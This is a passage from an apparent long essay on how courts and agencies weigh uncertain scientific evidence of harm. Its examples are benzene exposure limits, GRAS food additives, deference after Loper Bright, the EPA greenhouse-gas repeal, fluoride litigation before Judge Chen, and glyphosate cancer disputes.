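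Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to do something about it. This leaves OSHA to decide where in the millionfold range between them a risk becomes significant. The first figure is for a single drink, though, while the second is for a habit. Someone who drinks five glasses a day for 70 years drinks about 128,000, which raises the risk from one in a billion to roughly one in 8,000. Regulators who cite the one-in-a-billion figure as a lifetime risk make the gap look wider than it is.

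Stevens required OSHA to make a finding about the size of the risk, but he did not require certainty. The agency could use cautious assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, so it could rely on a minority of scientists.

Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the science of 1978 could not supply such an estimate of the risk. A rule that forbids action until someone can estimate the risk leaves workers exposed in the meantime, and the missing data will eventually come from counting their deaths. His argument is strongest for new substances and for diseases that take decades to appear, while Stevens's is strongest when a substance has long been in use and studies have found little harm at low doses.

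The two decisions are more alike than they seem. The EPA had also claimed to find a "significant risk", and the judges in the lead case accepted an imperfect calculation that linked the air in real cities to a worrying level of lead in the blood. OSHA had told the court that it could not make such a calculation for benzene.

Researchers had been following workers at rubber-film factories in Ohio, and better records of the workers' benzene exposure let OSHA estimate how leukemia deaths rose with the dose. In 1987 it reissued the 1 ppm limit, which is still in force. It estimated that 45 years of work at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 ppm. The risk at 10 ppm was 95 times the one Stevens had given as an example of a significant risk. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan (1989) estimated that the nine-year delay would eventually cause between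 30 and 490 leukemia deaths, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the dose calculations remained.

OSHA has sometimes concluded that it cannot meet the test. When it considered dust in cottonseed oil mills, every medical expert agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical checks for the workers. According to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency nevertheless found too little evidence to show both that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower limits would substantially reduce it.

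### Food additives: disagreement as a trigger

Under a 1958 law, a company that wants to put a new additive in food must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the additive is safe. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS), such as vegetable oil. To claim the exemption, a company needs technical evidence of safety, usually published studies, that scientists widely know and accept. Scientists needn't be unanimous, but the FDA says "a severe conflict among experts" rules out the exemption.

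This gives dissenting scientists unusual power. Bob loses his PCB lawsuit if the experts are evenly split, but an even split over a new sweetener means the company has to apply for approval, even if the dissenters are wrong. This is like the old *Frye* test, which kept out expert testimony that lacked general acceptance, except that here a lack of general acceptance leads to a review of the evidence.

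Objectors to genetically modified food tried to use that power. In 1992 the FDA had announced that it would presume such foods to be generally recognized as safe, reasoning that the added genetic material was of a kind already present in everything people eat. Companies could consult the agency before selling a modified food but did not have to. The FDA could still act against any food that looked dangerous. By the time a coalition that included scientists and religious leaders sued, companies were selling at least 36 of these foods.

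The coalition had evidence of disagreement within the FDA. One agency scientist had criticized the policy's scientific basis. Others had argued for a review before sale, and the head of a toxicology group had warned that modified plants could contain high levels of toxins. Outside scientists also gave sworn statements, and one of them called the technology "inherently risky".

In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala*, Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2000) acknowledged that these documents showed significant disagreement among experts, but ruled for the FDA. She refused to consider the outside statements that the agency did not have in 1992, because a court reviews a decision based on the information the agency had at the time. She also reasoned that lower-level staff comments in the internal memos did not invalidate the agency's final decision. The FDA said that the coalition had picked a few remarks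 out of 44,000 pages and that the final policy had addressed them. Kollar-Kotelly also thought that judges should be especially reluctant to overrule an agency on scientific questions within its expertise.

Each of these reasons is ordinary administrative law, but together they weaken the rule considerably. The statute makes the exemption depend on what qualified experts think. An FDA toxicologist is surely a qualified expert, but the judge treated the toxicologist's doubts as a step in the agency's deliberations instead of as evidence that experts disagreed. The best defense of the result is that the FDA had only announced a presumption. The staff were mostly worried about what might go wrong in particular plants, and the agency could still require a full petition for any such plant. That defense is weaker because companies did not have to tell the FDA what they were selling.

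Research so far has not confirmed the objectors' fears. A National Academies committee reviewed it in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### Who counts the experts?

Food companies often decide for themselves whether experts agree that a substance is safe. *Secret GRAS rule*, by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the practice, explains that manufacturers once had to petition the FDA to affirm that a substance was generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Under a rule that the FDA proposed in 1997 and completed in 2016, a company may reach that conclusion itself and start selling the substance without telling anyone, though many voluntarily notify the FDA. Consumer and environmental groups sued, arguing that the FDA had handed its duty to the industry. In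 *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al*, a federal judge in New York rejected the claim and upheld the rule.

Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined who made the safety judgments in 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had picked made 13%. Panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants made the rest, so none came from people selected independently of the company. That doesn't make the judgments wrong, but a company choosing its own panel has little reason to invite a toxicologist who objects. Because notification is voluntary, outside scientists may also not know about a substance they would object to.

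In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told the FDA to explore ending self-certification, and that September the government's list of planned regulations included a rule making GRAS notices mandatory. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and other Democrats, the Ensuring Safe and Toxic-Free Foods Act, would also bar experts with conflicts of interest from judging whether an ingredient is GRAS. A mandatory notice would at least let outside scientists register their disagreement. It would be a weaker protection than the 1958 approval process if a company could keep selling the ingredient while the FDA reviewed the notice.

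### Why judges let agencies choose

Kollar-Kotelly was following a line of Supreme Court decisions that included *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, although no permanent repository existed and the commission admitted that it was uncertain. The justices upheld the assumption without dissent, partly because the commission had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis. They held that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

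In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of an Oregon dam wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to redo part of its environmental study because state biologists had produced new evidence that the dam would harm fish. The Corps had experts who thought the new evidence changed little. The Supreme Court unanimously held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts, even if a judge would find the others more persuasive.

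Courts have decent reasons to defer to an agency on disputed science. Congress gave the job to the agency, which employs people who understand the subject. If judges decided for themselves which biologists were right, the answer could change from court to court. The agency's head also answers to an elected president, which matters because a decision on thin evidence is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

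But deference to agencies can support both cautious and less cautious decisions. It helped the EPA restrict lead, and it helped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that buried waste would stay in place. A scientist in the minority can win by persuading the agency, but will usually gain nothing by persuading only the judge. The agency must still address the contrary evidence and give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had failed to do so when it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars.

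### What *Loper Bright* changed

Courts also used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron* (1984), which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and if Congress has left a choice to the agency, they must respect the agency's decision within the limits Congress set.

The Court kept deference to agencies on questions of fact and policy, because a separate part of the law governing agencies requires it. In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the justices repeated that courts should defer substantially to an agency's judgment about which environmental effects to study and how closely.

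In the lead case, judges would now decide for themselves what "endanger" means, though they would still defer to the EPA on whether exhaust was poisoning children. Wright had given great weight to the EPA's interpretation of the word as well as to the dictionary. The benzene decision would look much the same, because Stevens read the statute for himself and rejected the government's reading. But Kollar-Kotelly relied on *Chevron* when she accepted the FDA's view that consumers' wish to know about genetic modification didn't make it a "material" fact requiring a label. A judge today would have to decide what "material" means without deferring to the FDA.

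So *Loper Bright* gives judges more control over how much proof a statute requires, but very little over which experts to believe. This distinction already matters in the largest current dispute over an uncertain harm.

### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

In 1977 Congress revised the Clean Air Act to match Wright's reading. The EPA must set standards for new vehicles if, in the Administrator's judgment, their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. Two years later the EPA found that they endanger the public, and an appeals court upheld this finding in 2012, citing the leaded gasoline case.

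The EPA proposed to repeal the finding in July 2025. It argued mainly that the act did not authorize the finding, but it also questioned the science. For this it drew on a draft report by the five scientists whose work the attorneys general later cited against the judges' climate chapter. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would do less economic damage than most people believe and that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. More than 85 other scientists published a long rebuttal, and a National Academies committee concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

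The EPA completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, after concluding that this part of the act does not cover global climate change and that limits on American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate. It did not rely on the five scientists' report. If it had, it could have cited *Marsh* to claim the right to choose among experts, but it would also have had to explain why it preferred these five to nearly everyone else and why it was abandoning its own 2009 factual findings. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, abandoning such findings requires a more detailed justification than adopting a new policy does.

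The EPA's futility argument repeats Ethyl's claim that a regulator must consider each source by itself. The EPA has better numbers than Ethyl had, because American vehicles produce only a few percent of the world's greenhouse gases, while exhaust supplied most of the lead in the air. But nearly every source of greenhouse gases is small by that standard, so if regulators could dismiss each one as too small, they would regulate none of them.

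The EPA had changed its reasoning late in the process. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, by Menton (2026), a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, quotes a motion by the challengers. In it, they say that the proposal had based the futility argument on the five scientists' draft, but that the final rule replaced it with a new analysis built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Judge Wilkey similarly objected in 1976 that the EPA had relied on studies that critics had no proper chance to answer.

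The first challenge reached the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, and a coalition that included Massachusetts and California filed its own on March 19. Menton (2026) reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. In July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo the futility analysis. Watts Up With That? (2026), a website hostile to climate regulation, accuses them in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029. The challengers say they asked because nobody had a chance to comment on the new analysis. Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on November 19.

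The EPA avoided a fight over the science by relying on the statute, but after *Loper Bright* that meant giving up most of its claim to deference. The statutory argument could also make the repeal last longer. A later administration could answer a scientific argument with better evidence, but if the courts agree that the act doesn't cover climate change, only Congress could restore the EPA's power to make the finding.

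## Fluoride in drinking water: a judge assesses the risk

Judges who review the EPA's decisions normally leave disputed science to the agency, but the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress strengthened in June 2016, makes an exception. Anyone may petition the EPA to restrict a chemical, and if the agency refuses, the petitioner can sue and have a judge decide the question afresh, without deferring to the EPA. The petitioner must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" to health. The judge may consider only the risk, not costs or other factors. If the petitioner wins, the judge orders the EPA to write a rule, but the agency chooses what kind, from a warning label to a ban.

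American towns have added fluoride to tap water since the 1940s to prevent tooth decay, and the recommended level is now 0.7 milligrams per liter (mg/L). In November 2016 the campaign group Food & Water Watch, along with other organizations and parents, asked the EPA to stop the practice because they believed it lowered children's intelligence. When the EPA refused three months later, they sued in San Francisco. The agency argued that the plaintiffs had to supply the equivalent of one of its own full risk evaluations. Judge Edward Chen rejected that argument in 2019, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Orders EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water under TSCA*.

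### Two trials

Chen heard the case without a jury, beginning with seven days in June 2020. The EPA argued that the petitioners' case failed because they had not done a systematic review, in which reviewers search for all the relevant studies and assess them under rules fixed in advance. The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research program, was then finishing such a review of fluoride, but the two sides had agreed not to present it.

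In August 2020 Chen paused the case instead of ruling. He doubted that the petitioners had standing, and he wanted to see the NTP review and other new research. The petitioners sent the EPA a second petition, which it also refused. By 2022 both sides wanted Chen to end the pause and rule on the evidence from the first trial. He ended the pause but insisted on hearing the new evidence. He accepted that the petitioners had standing because one member of Food & Water Watch had a new baby, planned to have more children and had spent money avoiding fluoridated water.

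The second trial began in January 2024 and lasted ten days. The petitioners' experts included Howard Hu, Bruce Lanphear and Philippe Grandjean, who study how pollutants affect children, and Kathleen Thiessen, a specialist in risk assessment. The EPA relied on Stanley Barone, one of its scientists, and David Savitz, an epidemiologist who had sat on a National Academies committee that criticized a draft of the NTP review.

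### High and low exposures

Scientists at the National Toxicology Program (NTP) found 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. They rated 19 as high quality, and in 18 of these, children with more fluoride had lower IQs. The same was true in 46 of the 53 weaker studies. The NTP concluded with moderate confidence that exposures above 1.5 mg/L are associated with lower IQ. But in 16 of the 19 better studies, researchers had measured fluoride and intelligence at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. For exposures below 1.5 mg/L, including those from American tap water, the NTP said more studies were needed.

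The EPA's experts largely accepted the conclusion about high exposures. The dispute was about low exposures, and the best evidence on those came from studies that measured fluoride in pregnant women's urine and later tested their children. In Mexico City, an extra 0.5 mg/L in the mother's urine was associated with an IQ 2.5 points lower in the child. In six Canadian cities, an extra 1 mg/L was associated with an IQ about 4.5 points lower in boys, but there was no significant link in girls. A Danish study of 837 mothers and children, the largest of the three, found no significant link.

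Chen did not think the Danish result contradicted the others. Nearly everyone gets some fluoride from tea, food or toothpaste, so at low levels the "exposed" and "unexposed" mothers differ very little, and researchers can easily miss a small effect. Savitz agreed with the general point. But it only explains how the Danish team could have missed an effect, and doesn't show that there was one. Baccarelli's criticisms of the sibling studies of acetaminophen had the same limitation.

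In a Spanish study, each extra 1 mg/L of fluoride in mothers' urine was associated with an IQ 15 points higher in boys. Savitz himself doubted that fluoride could do that. The benefit also disappeared, as it shouldn't have, when the researchers left out a standard correction for diluted urine, and the mothers may have eaten a lot of fish, which contains both fluoride and fats that are good for the brain. Researchers in Calgary, which stopped fluoridating in 2011, found no loss of intelligence among children whose mothers had drunk fluoridated water. Chen gave this study little weight because women store fluoride in their bones and release it during pregnancy, so some of the "unexposed" children may have been exposed. These criticisms are reasonable, but Chen looked much harder for flaws in the studies that found no loss of IQ than in those that did.

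### The calculation

In September 2024 Chen ruled for the petitioners. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024), follows the EPA's own method for evaluating chemicals. The assessor finds the level at which the chemical becomes hazardous, estimates how much of it people are exposed to, and checks whether the gap between the two is wide enough. If it isn't, there is a risk, and the assessor decides whether that risk is unreasonable.

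The gap matters because some people are more sensitive than others. The EPA's default is a factor of ten, so exposure must be no more than a tenth of the hazard level. Chen chose 4 mg/L in drinking water as a hazard level that even the EPA's witnesses could hardly dispute. The highest safe level is then

4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 mg/L.

Fluoridated water contains 0.7 mg/L, or 1.75 times as much.

Chen thought he was being generous to the EPA. Researchers had seen lower IQs at 4 mg/L, and he said the margin should be 100 when it is measured from a level with an observed effect rather than one without. He also thought 1.5 mg/L would have been a reasonable hazard level. The table shows how much these choices matter.

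| Hazard level in water | Margin | Highest safe level | How far 0.7 mg/L exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mg/L | 10 | 0.4 mg/L | 1.75 times |
| 4 mg/L | 100 | 0.04 mg/L | 17.5 times |
| 1.5 mg/L | 10 | 0.15 mg/L | 4.7 times |

With a margin of ten, water fluoridated at 0.7 mg/L would pass only if the hazard level were at least 7 mg/L. So Chen could rule against the EPA without deciding whether 0.7 mg/L harms anyone.

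This answers one common criticism. Campaign for Dental Health's *Decision in EPA Case*, from a group that supports fluoridation, points out that the National Academies had warned against using the NTP review to draw "any conclusions regarding low fluoride exposure concentrations". But in this calculation Chen used the research only for high exposures, then applied the margin to reach a conclusion about tap water. A stronger criticism would question whether a tenfold margin makes sense for fluoride.

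Chen also did a second calculation, which, unlike the first, depended on the low-exposure studies. Grandjean and his colleagues had pooled the Mexican, Canadian and Danish data and estimated that 0.45 mg/L of fluoride in a mother's urine was associated with a loss of one IQ point in her child. The lower end of the confidence interval was 0.28 mg/L, which assessors can use as a cautious hazard level. Chen put the median urinary fluoride level for pregnant women in fluoridated American communities at 0.8 mg/L, with one in twenty above 1.89 mg/L. Most of them were therefore above the hazard level before he applied any margin.

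The EPA objected that urine contains fluoride from every source, including toothpaste. Chen replied that the law lets an assessor consider a person's total exposure, and that about half of that exposure came from fluoridated water. The EPA itself had argued for considering total exposure in the 1970s, when the lead companies wanted it to ignore the lead in food and paint.

The EPA also questioned the assumption that IQ falls in a straight line as fluoride rises. Grandjean's earlier analysis, which did not include the Danish data, had used a curve and produced a hazard level of 0.768 mg/L. Chen doubled this to 1.536 mg/L to allow for the missing data, which still left a margin of only 1.9 at the median exposure. He cited no expert for the doubling. It was probably generous to the EPA, but people worry about judges improvising like this when they assess toxicology.

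If half of the 0.8 mg/L comes from tap water and the straight-line estimate is right, fluoridation lowers an average child's IQ by about 0.9 points (0.4 ÷ 0.45). Chen's summary gives a one-point drop for each 0.28 mg/L as the expected effect, but that figure is the cautious end of the range and raises the loss to 1.4 points. Nobody could detect either loss in a single child. Chen still considered the risk unreasonable, because even one or two points can affect education and earnings and because more than two million pregnant women and babies were exposed. The EPA had acted on other chemicals when 500 people or fewer were at risk.

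### What Chen left undecided

Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health". He had found it more likely than not that the margin was too small, which is different from finding that children are probably losing IQ points. A toxicologist could think that 0.7 mg/L is probably harmless and still agree with him. Under the EPA's method, the petitioners did not have to prove that fluoride causes the loss even at high doses, because an association was enough to identify a hazard, though it would not have been enough for the families who sued over acetaminophen to win.

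The judge also didn't weigh the benefits, which is the dental profession's main complaint. The American Dental Association (ADA) says that fluoridation prevents at least a quarter of tooth decay, and dentists worry most about children who rarely see a dentist. The petitioners reply in Food & Water Watch's *Victory! Court Requires EPA to Strengthen Regulations on Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2024) that fluoride works mostly on the surface of the teeth, so toothpaste is enough, and that tooth decay has fallen just as much in western European countries that don't fluoridate. In a review for the research organization Cochrane, Zipporah Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues (2024) estimated that starting fluoridation now prevents about one decayed baby tooth for every four children. The benefit was much larger in studies from before 1975, when fewer people used fluoride toothpaste.

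The statute required Chen to consider only the risk. The EPA could have weighed the benefits later, when it chose a rule. This separation works well enough for a solvent, but it is awkward for something that people take for their health, because the useful dose may be more than a tenth of the harmful one. For example, in 2001 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that up to 4,500 micrograms of vitamin A a day would not cause birth defects. A tenfold margin would limit pregnant women to 450, but the committee recommended 770.

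Borst (2024), in *Fluoride ruling pushes EPA for regulatory action*, described the fluoride ruling as an unusual case of a judge ruling on the scientific merits and siding against an agency's experts. In Law360's *Fluoride Ruling Charts Path To Bypass EPA Risk Evaluations* (2024), industry lawyers were concerned that other groups could use petitions in the same way.

### Who chooses the evidence

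The EPA appealed but did not challenge Chen's scientific findings. It argued that he should have considered only the evidence in the original petition. It also disputed the plaintiffs' standing because, according to National Law Review, the one member whose injury counted lived where the water naturally contains fluoride.

On May 21, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling. They wrote in their *Memorandum* (2026) that Chen had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". Under the American principle of party presentation, the two sides choose the issues and the evidence, and the judge acts as a neutral referee. The judges said Chen could invite the petitioners to fix their problem with standing, but he could not refuse to rule on the first trial or wait for a review that both sides had agreed to leave out. They said nothing about whether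 fluoridated water is dangerous. They told Chen to rule "based solely on the first trial record" and to reconsider standing.

They did not accept the EPA's argument about the original petition. Both sides had used newer evidence at the first trial, so Chen could consider it too. Whether petitioners in other cases can use newer evidence remains open, and the order is not binding precedent.

The judges relied on a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court rebuked their own court, the Ninth Circuit, for inviting outside groups to argue a legal theory that the defendant never raised. The petitioners replied that Chen had introduced no new theory and had only wanted better evidence on the claim they had brought. The judges answered that the principle behind that decision covers facts as well as law.

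The principle makes sense because a judge who keeps a case open until a particular study appears is deciding when there is enough evidence, and the losing side will suspect him of waiting for the answer he wanted. Here the wait helped the petitioners. Still, it is a little odd that the EPA won because the judge waited for a systematic review, since the agency had attacked the petitioners for not having one.

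The principle also makes more sense in a dispute about money, where two companies can agree to leave out a document because only they will suffer if the verdict is wrong. Chen was deciding about a risk to everyone who drinks fluoridated water, and they had not agreed to leave anything out. Judges can also appoint their own experts, as Pointer did in the breast implant litigation, and the appeals judges didn't explain how that power fits with their view of a judge's role. Less than two months after their ruling, the Second Circuit suggested that Cote invite both sides in the acetaminophen litigation to address newer research.

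### Ruling on the evidence of 2020

Chen must now use evidence more than six years old to decide whether fluoridation poses an unreasonable risk. The Mexican and Canadian studies had appeared by the first trial, but the final NTP review and Grandjean's pooled analyses had not, so the petitioners lose much of their best material. In *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, their lawyer, Michael Connett, told E&E News that the court had ordered Chen to "travel back in time to August 2020".

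The EPA also loses evidence, because the Danish, Spanish and Calgary results all came out after the first trial. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter* cites more recent work, including a November 2025 study of nearly 27,000 Americans, in which children who drank water with the recommended amount of fluoride did slightly better on tests in secondary school. If that finding holds up, it is a serious problem for the petitioners, but Chen may not consider it.

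A judge has to set some cutoff for evidence, because researchers will keep publishing on fluoride. An old cutoff does more harm in a decision about what millions of people should drink next year than in a private lawsuit. It would do less harm here if Chen found a risk, because the EPA could consider current research when it wrote the rule. If he found none, the petitioners could file a new petition based on everything published since. That would be a cleaner way to update the science, but the first petition took almost eight years to produce a ruling.

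The petitioners may also try to overturn the order. In Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), dated August 4, they asked for until October 19 to petition the Supreme Court, partly because they were waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence of standing Chen could consider. There is no sign yet of a Supreme Court petition or a new ruling from Chen. According to Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026), the petitioners asked the Ninth Circuit on November 12 to reconsider. This claim needs confirmation because the website is unreliable and the normal deadline passed in early July.

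The EPA is also reviewing fluoride's toxicity under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act. The ADA believes Chen's ruling was one reason the agency sped up this review, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for deliberative approach in EPA fluoride review*. The association had applauded the appeals court for sending Chen back to the old evidence, and a week later it wrote to the EPA asking it to include the latest studies in its review.

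## Glyphosate: one body of evidence, several answers

The fluoride dispute has mostly stayed with one judge and one agency. By contrast, scientific panels, regulators, juries and appeals courts in America and Europe have considered whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, and they have reached different results from much the same studies.

For decades, glyphosate was the active ingredient in Roundup, which the American company Monsanto introduced in 1974. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) estimates that American farms used about 280 million pounds of glyphosate a year between 2012 and 2018. People who make or spray it for a living have the highest exposures. Most of the argument is about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers that about one in 50 Americans develops at some point.

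### Why the agencies disagreed

In March 2015, seventeen experts meeting at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". *The Truth About Glyphosate* (Pollard, 2026) explains that they had only "limited" evidence from people, but also used evidence from animals and from research on how the chemical affects cells. That November, the EU's food safety agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. The EPA had considered it unlikely to cause cancer since 1991 and repeated that conclusion in 2017.

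The usual explanation, that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk, accounts for only part of the disagreement. IARC puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco because the evidence that each can cause cancer is equally convincing, although smoking is far more dangerous. So "probably carcinogenic" describes the strength of the evidence, not a gardener's chance of getting lymphoma. This explains how another World Health Organization panel could conclude in 2016 that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. But the European Chemicals Agency also classifies chemicals by hazard, and it decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen.

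The agencies also relied on different studies. IARC uses only research that the public can read, while regulators also receive unpublished studies from manufacturers. In a 2019 paper, Charles Benbrook, who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests for genetic damage. About 70% of the published tests that IARC relied on found damage, compared with about 1% of the unpublished industry tests that the EPA relied on. The difference doesn't show who was right, because journals' preference for positive results and companies' preference for negative ones could both have contributed to it.

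Most of the industry tests used pure glyphosate, but farmworkers spray mixtures such as Roundup, which include soapy chemicals that help the glyphosate stick to leaves and soak in. IARC gave more weight to tests of the mixtures. If one of the other ingredients damages cells, both agencies could be right, IARC about Roundup and the EPA about glyphosate alone.

Sometimes the agencies disagreed about the same animals. In a study from the early 1980s, researchers divided about 200 male mice into four groups and gave them increasing doses of glyphosate. The numbers with kidney tumors were 1, 0, 1 and 3. If one compares only the highest-dose group with the untreated mice, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. A test for a rising trend across all four groups puts the figure at about 3%, which passes the usual .05 cut-off. IARC used the trend test, while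 European regulators had at first relied on comparing pairs of groups. (Even the tumor in the untreated group is disputed, because a pathologist working for Monsanto found it when he re-examined the slides.)

A better objection from regulators was that the mice in the top dose group ate food that was 3% glyphosate. A 2025 study of rats partly addressed this. Environmental Health News' *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports that the rats developed tumors at doses regulators consider safe. Bayer criticized the methods and credibility of the Italian institute that ran the study.

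### Farmers and lymphoma

Studies of people should matter most, but they conflict too. In a 2008 study, Mikael Eriksson and colleagues asked Swedish lymphoma patients and healthy people about their past use of pesticides. The patients were about twice as likely to have used glyphosate, but the estimate came from only 29 patients and 18 healthy people who had used it. Patients looking for a reason for their illness may also remember their exposures better than healthy people do.

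Researchers can avoid that problem by asking people before they become ill. Zimmer's *Long-term Study Finds That the Pesticide Glyphosate Does Not Cause Cancer* describes how the Agricultural Health Study did this with nearly 90,000 farmers, other pesticide users and spouses in Iowa and North Carolina. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 of the people who applied pesticides, and found no more lymphoma among the heaviest users of glyphosate than among those who had never used it. But more than a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use, as glyphosate was becoming much more common. Errors in those estimates can hide a modest effect. Maria Leon and colleagues (2019) combined these data with records of farmers in France and Norway and again found no overall increase in lymphoma.

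In *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2019), Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the American study with five smaller ones. They used only the most heavily exposed group in each, reasoning that a real effect should be clearest there.

| Study | Comparison | Relative risk of lymphoma | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Any use against none | 2.02 | 1.10 to 3.71 |
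| Andreotti and colleagues | Heaviest users against non-users | 0.87 | 0.64 to 1.20 |
| Leon and colleagues | Any use against none | 0.95 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most exposed groups in six studies | 1.41 | 1.13 to 1.75 |

Lianne Sheppard, senior author on the last study, said it left her "even more convinced" that glyphosate is carcinogenic, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto's Roundup weed killer boosts cancer risk* (2019). If her team's figure is right, heavy use raises a person's lifetime risk of lymphoma from about 2% to 2.8%. The formula from the Bendectin case then gives a 29% chance that glyphosate caused a heavy user's lymphoma. A plaintiff's lawyer would prefer the Swedish figure of 2.36 for people who had used glyphosate on more than ten days, which gives a 58% chance.

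The human evidence alone looks too weak to show that glyphosate causes lymphoma, since the largest study found no increase and Zhang's result depends heavily on the smaller studies. The evidence is also too imprecise to rule out a small effect in people who spray glyphosate for years.

### Twenty-four verdicts

IARC's classification set off a wave of lawsuits. In 2018 Judge Vince Chhabria, who was managing the federal cases in San Francisco, had to decide whether juries could hear the plaintiffs' experts. He thought the evidence as a whole was too equivocal for a firm conclusion, but he admitted three of them. (The expert whose exclusion the Ninth Circuit upheld in *Engilis* testified about one man's cancer.)

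By February 2026 juries had found for Bayer 13 times and for plaintiffs 11 times, according to Fortune's *Bayer reaches $7.25 billion settlement over claims that Roundup caused cancer* (2026). The first jury awarded Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, $289 million in 2018, which judges later cut to $20.5 million. In March 2025 a Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion, which Bayer's *Managing the Roundup™ Litigation* breaks down into $65 million to compensate the plaintiff and $2 billion to punish the company.

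Punitive damages depend on how the jury thinks a company behaved, so a huge verdict doesn't show that the science is strong. Monsanto's internal documents made a bad impression. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides, points out that a Monsanto employee extensively edited a supposedly independent review of IARC's finding, although the published disclosure said no employee had reviewed it. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential safety review from 2000, partly because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit. These are good reasons to discount the papers involved and to distrust the company, but they don't affect the Agricultural Health Study, which government scientists ran.

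### "Not likely" goes back to the EPA

In 2020 the EPA reaffirmed its position in a decision on keeping glyphosate registered for sale, and environmental and farmworker groups challenged that decision in court. In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out the part of the decision on human health, saying the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for judging whether a chemical causes cancer.

Those guidelines give the EPA several possible conclusions, including "inadequate information", "suggestive evidence" and the most reassuring, "not likely to be carcinogenic". The EPA chose "not likely" even though it had said that it could not tell from the human studies whether glyphosate was linked to lymphoma. In a passage that Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2022) quotes, the judges objected that the agency had discounted studies finding a higher risk because "chance and/or bias" could explain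 them. They also thought it had dismissed rodent tumors for reasons its guidelines did not support.

Judges usually defer to agencies on disputed science, so this was a serious defeat. But the court found only that the EPA's reasons were inadequate. It did not say that glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA promised to explain itself better and kept its view. It said it could not meet the court's October 2022 deadline and withdrew the whole decision, according to Food Safety Magazine. More than four years later, it has not issued a replacement. The agency says it will finish a new assessment of the risks to human health in late 2026 and then ask for public comment.

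In late 2025 the health department asked NIEHS to assess glyphosate. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had been on the plaintiff's legal team in the first Roundup trial. NIEHS scientists released three reviews of the same research in November 2026. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the scientists found strong evidence of cancer in animals and plausible ways for glyphosate to cause it. The human studies were less consistent but linked glyphosate to lymphoma and related cancers.

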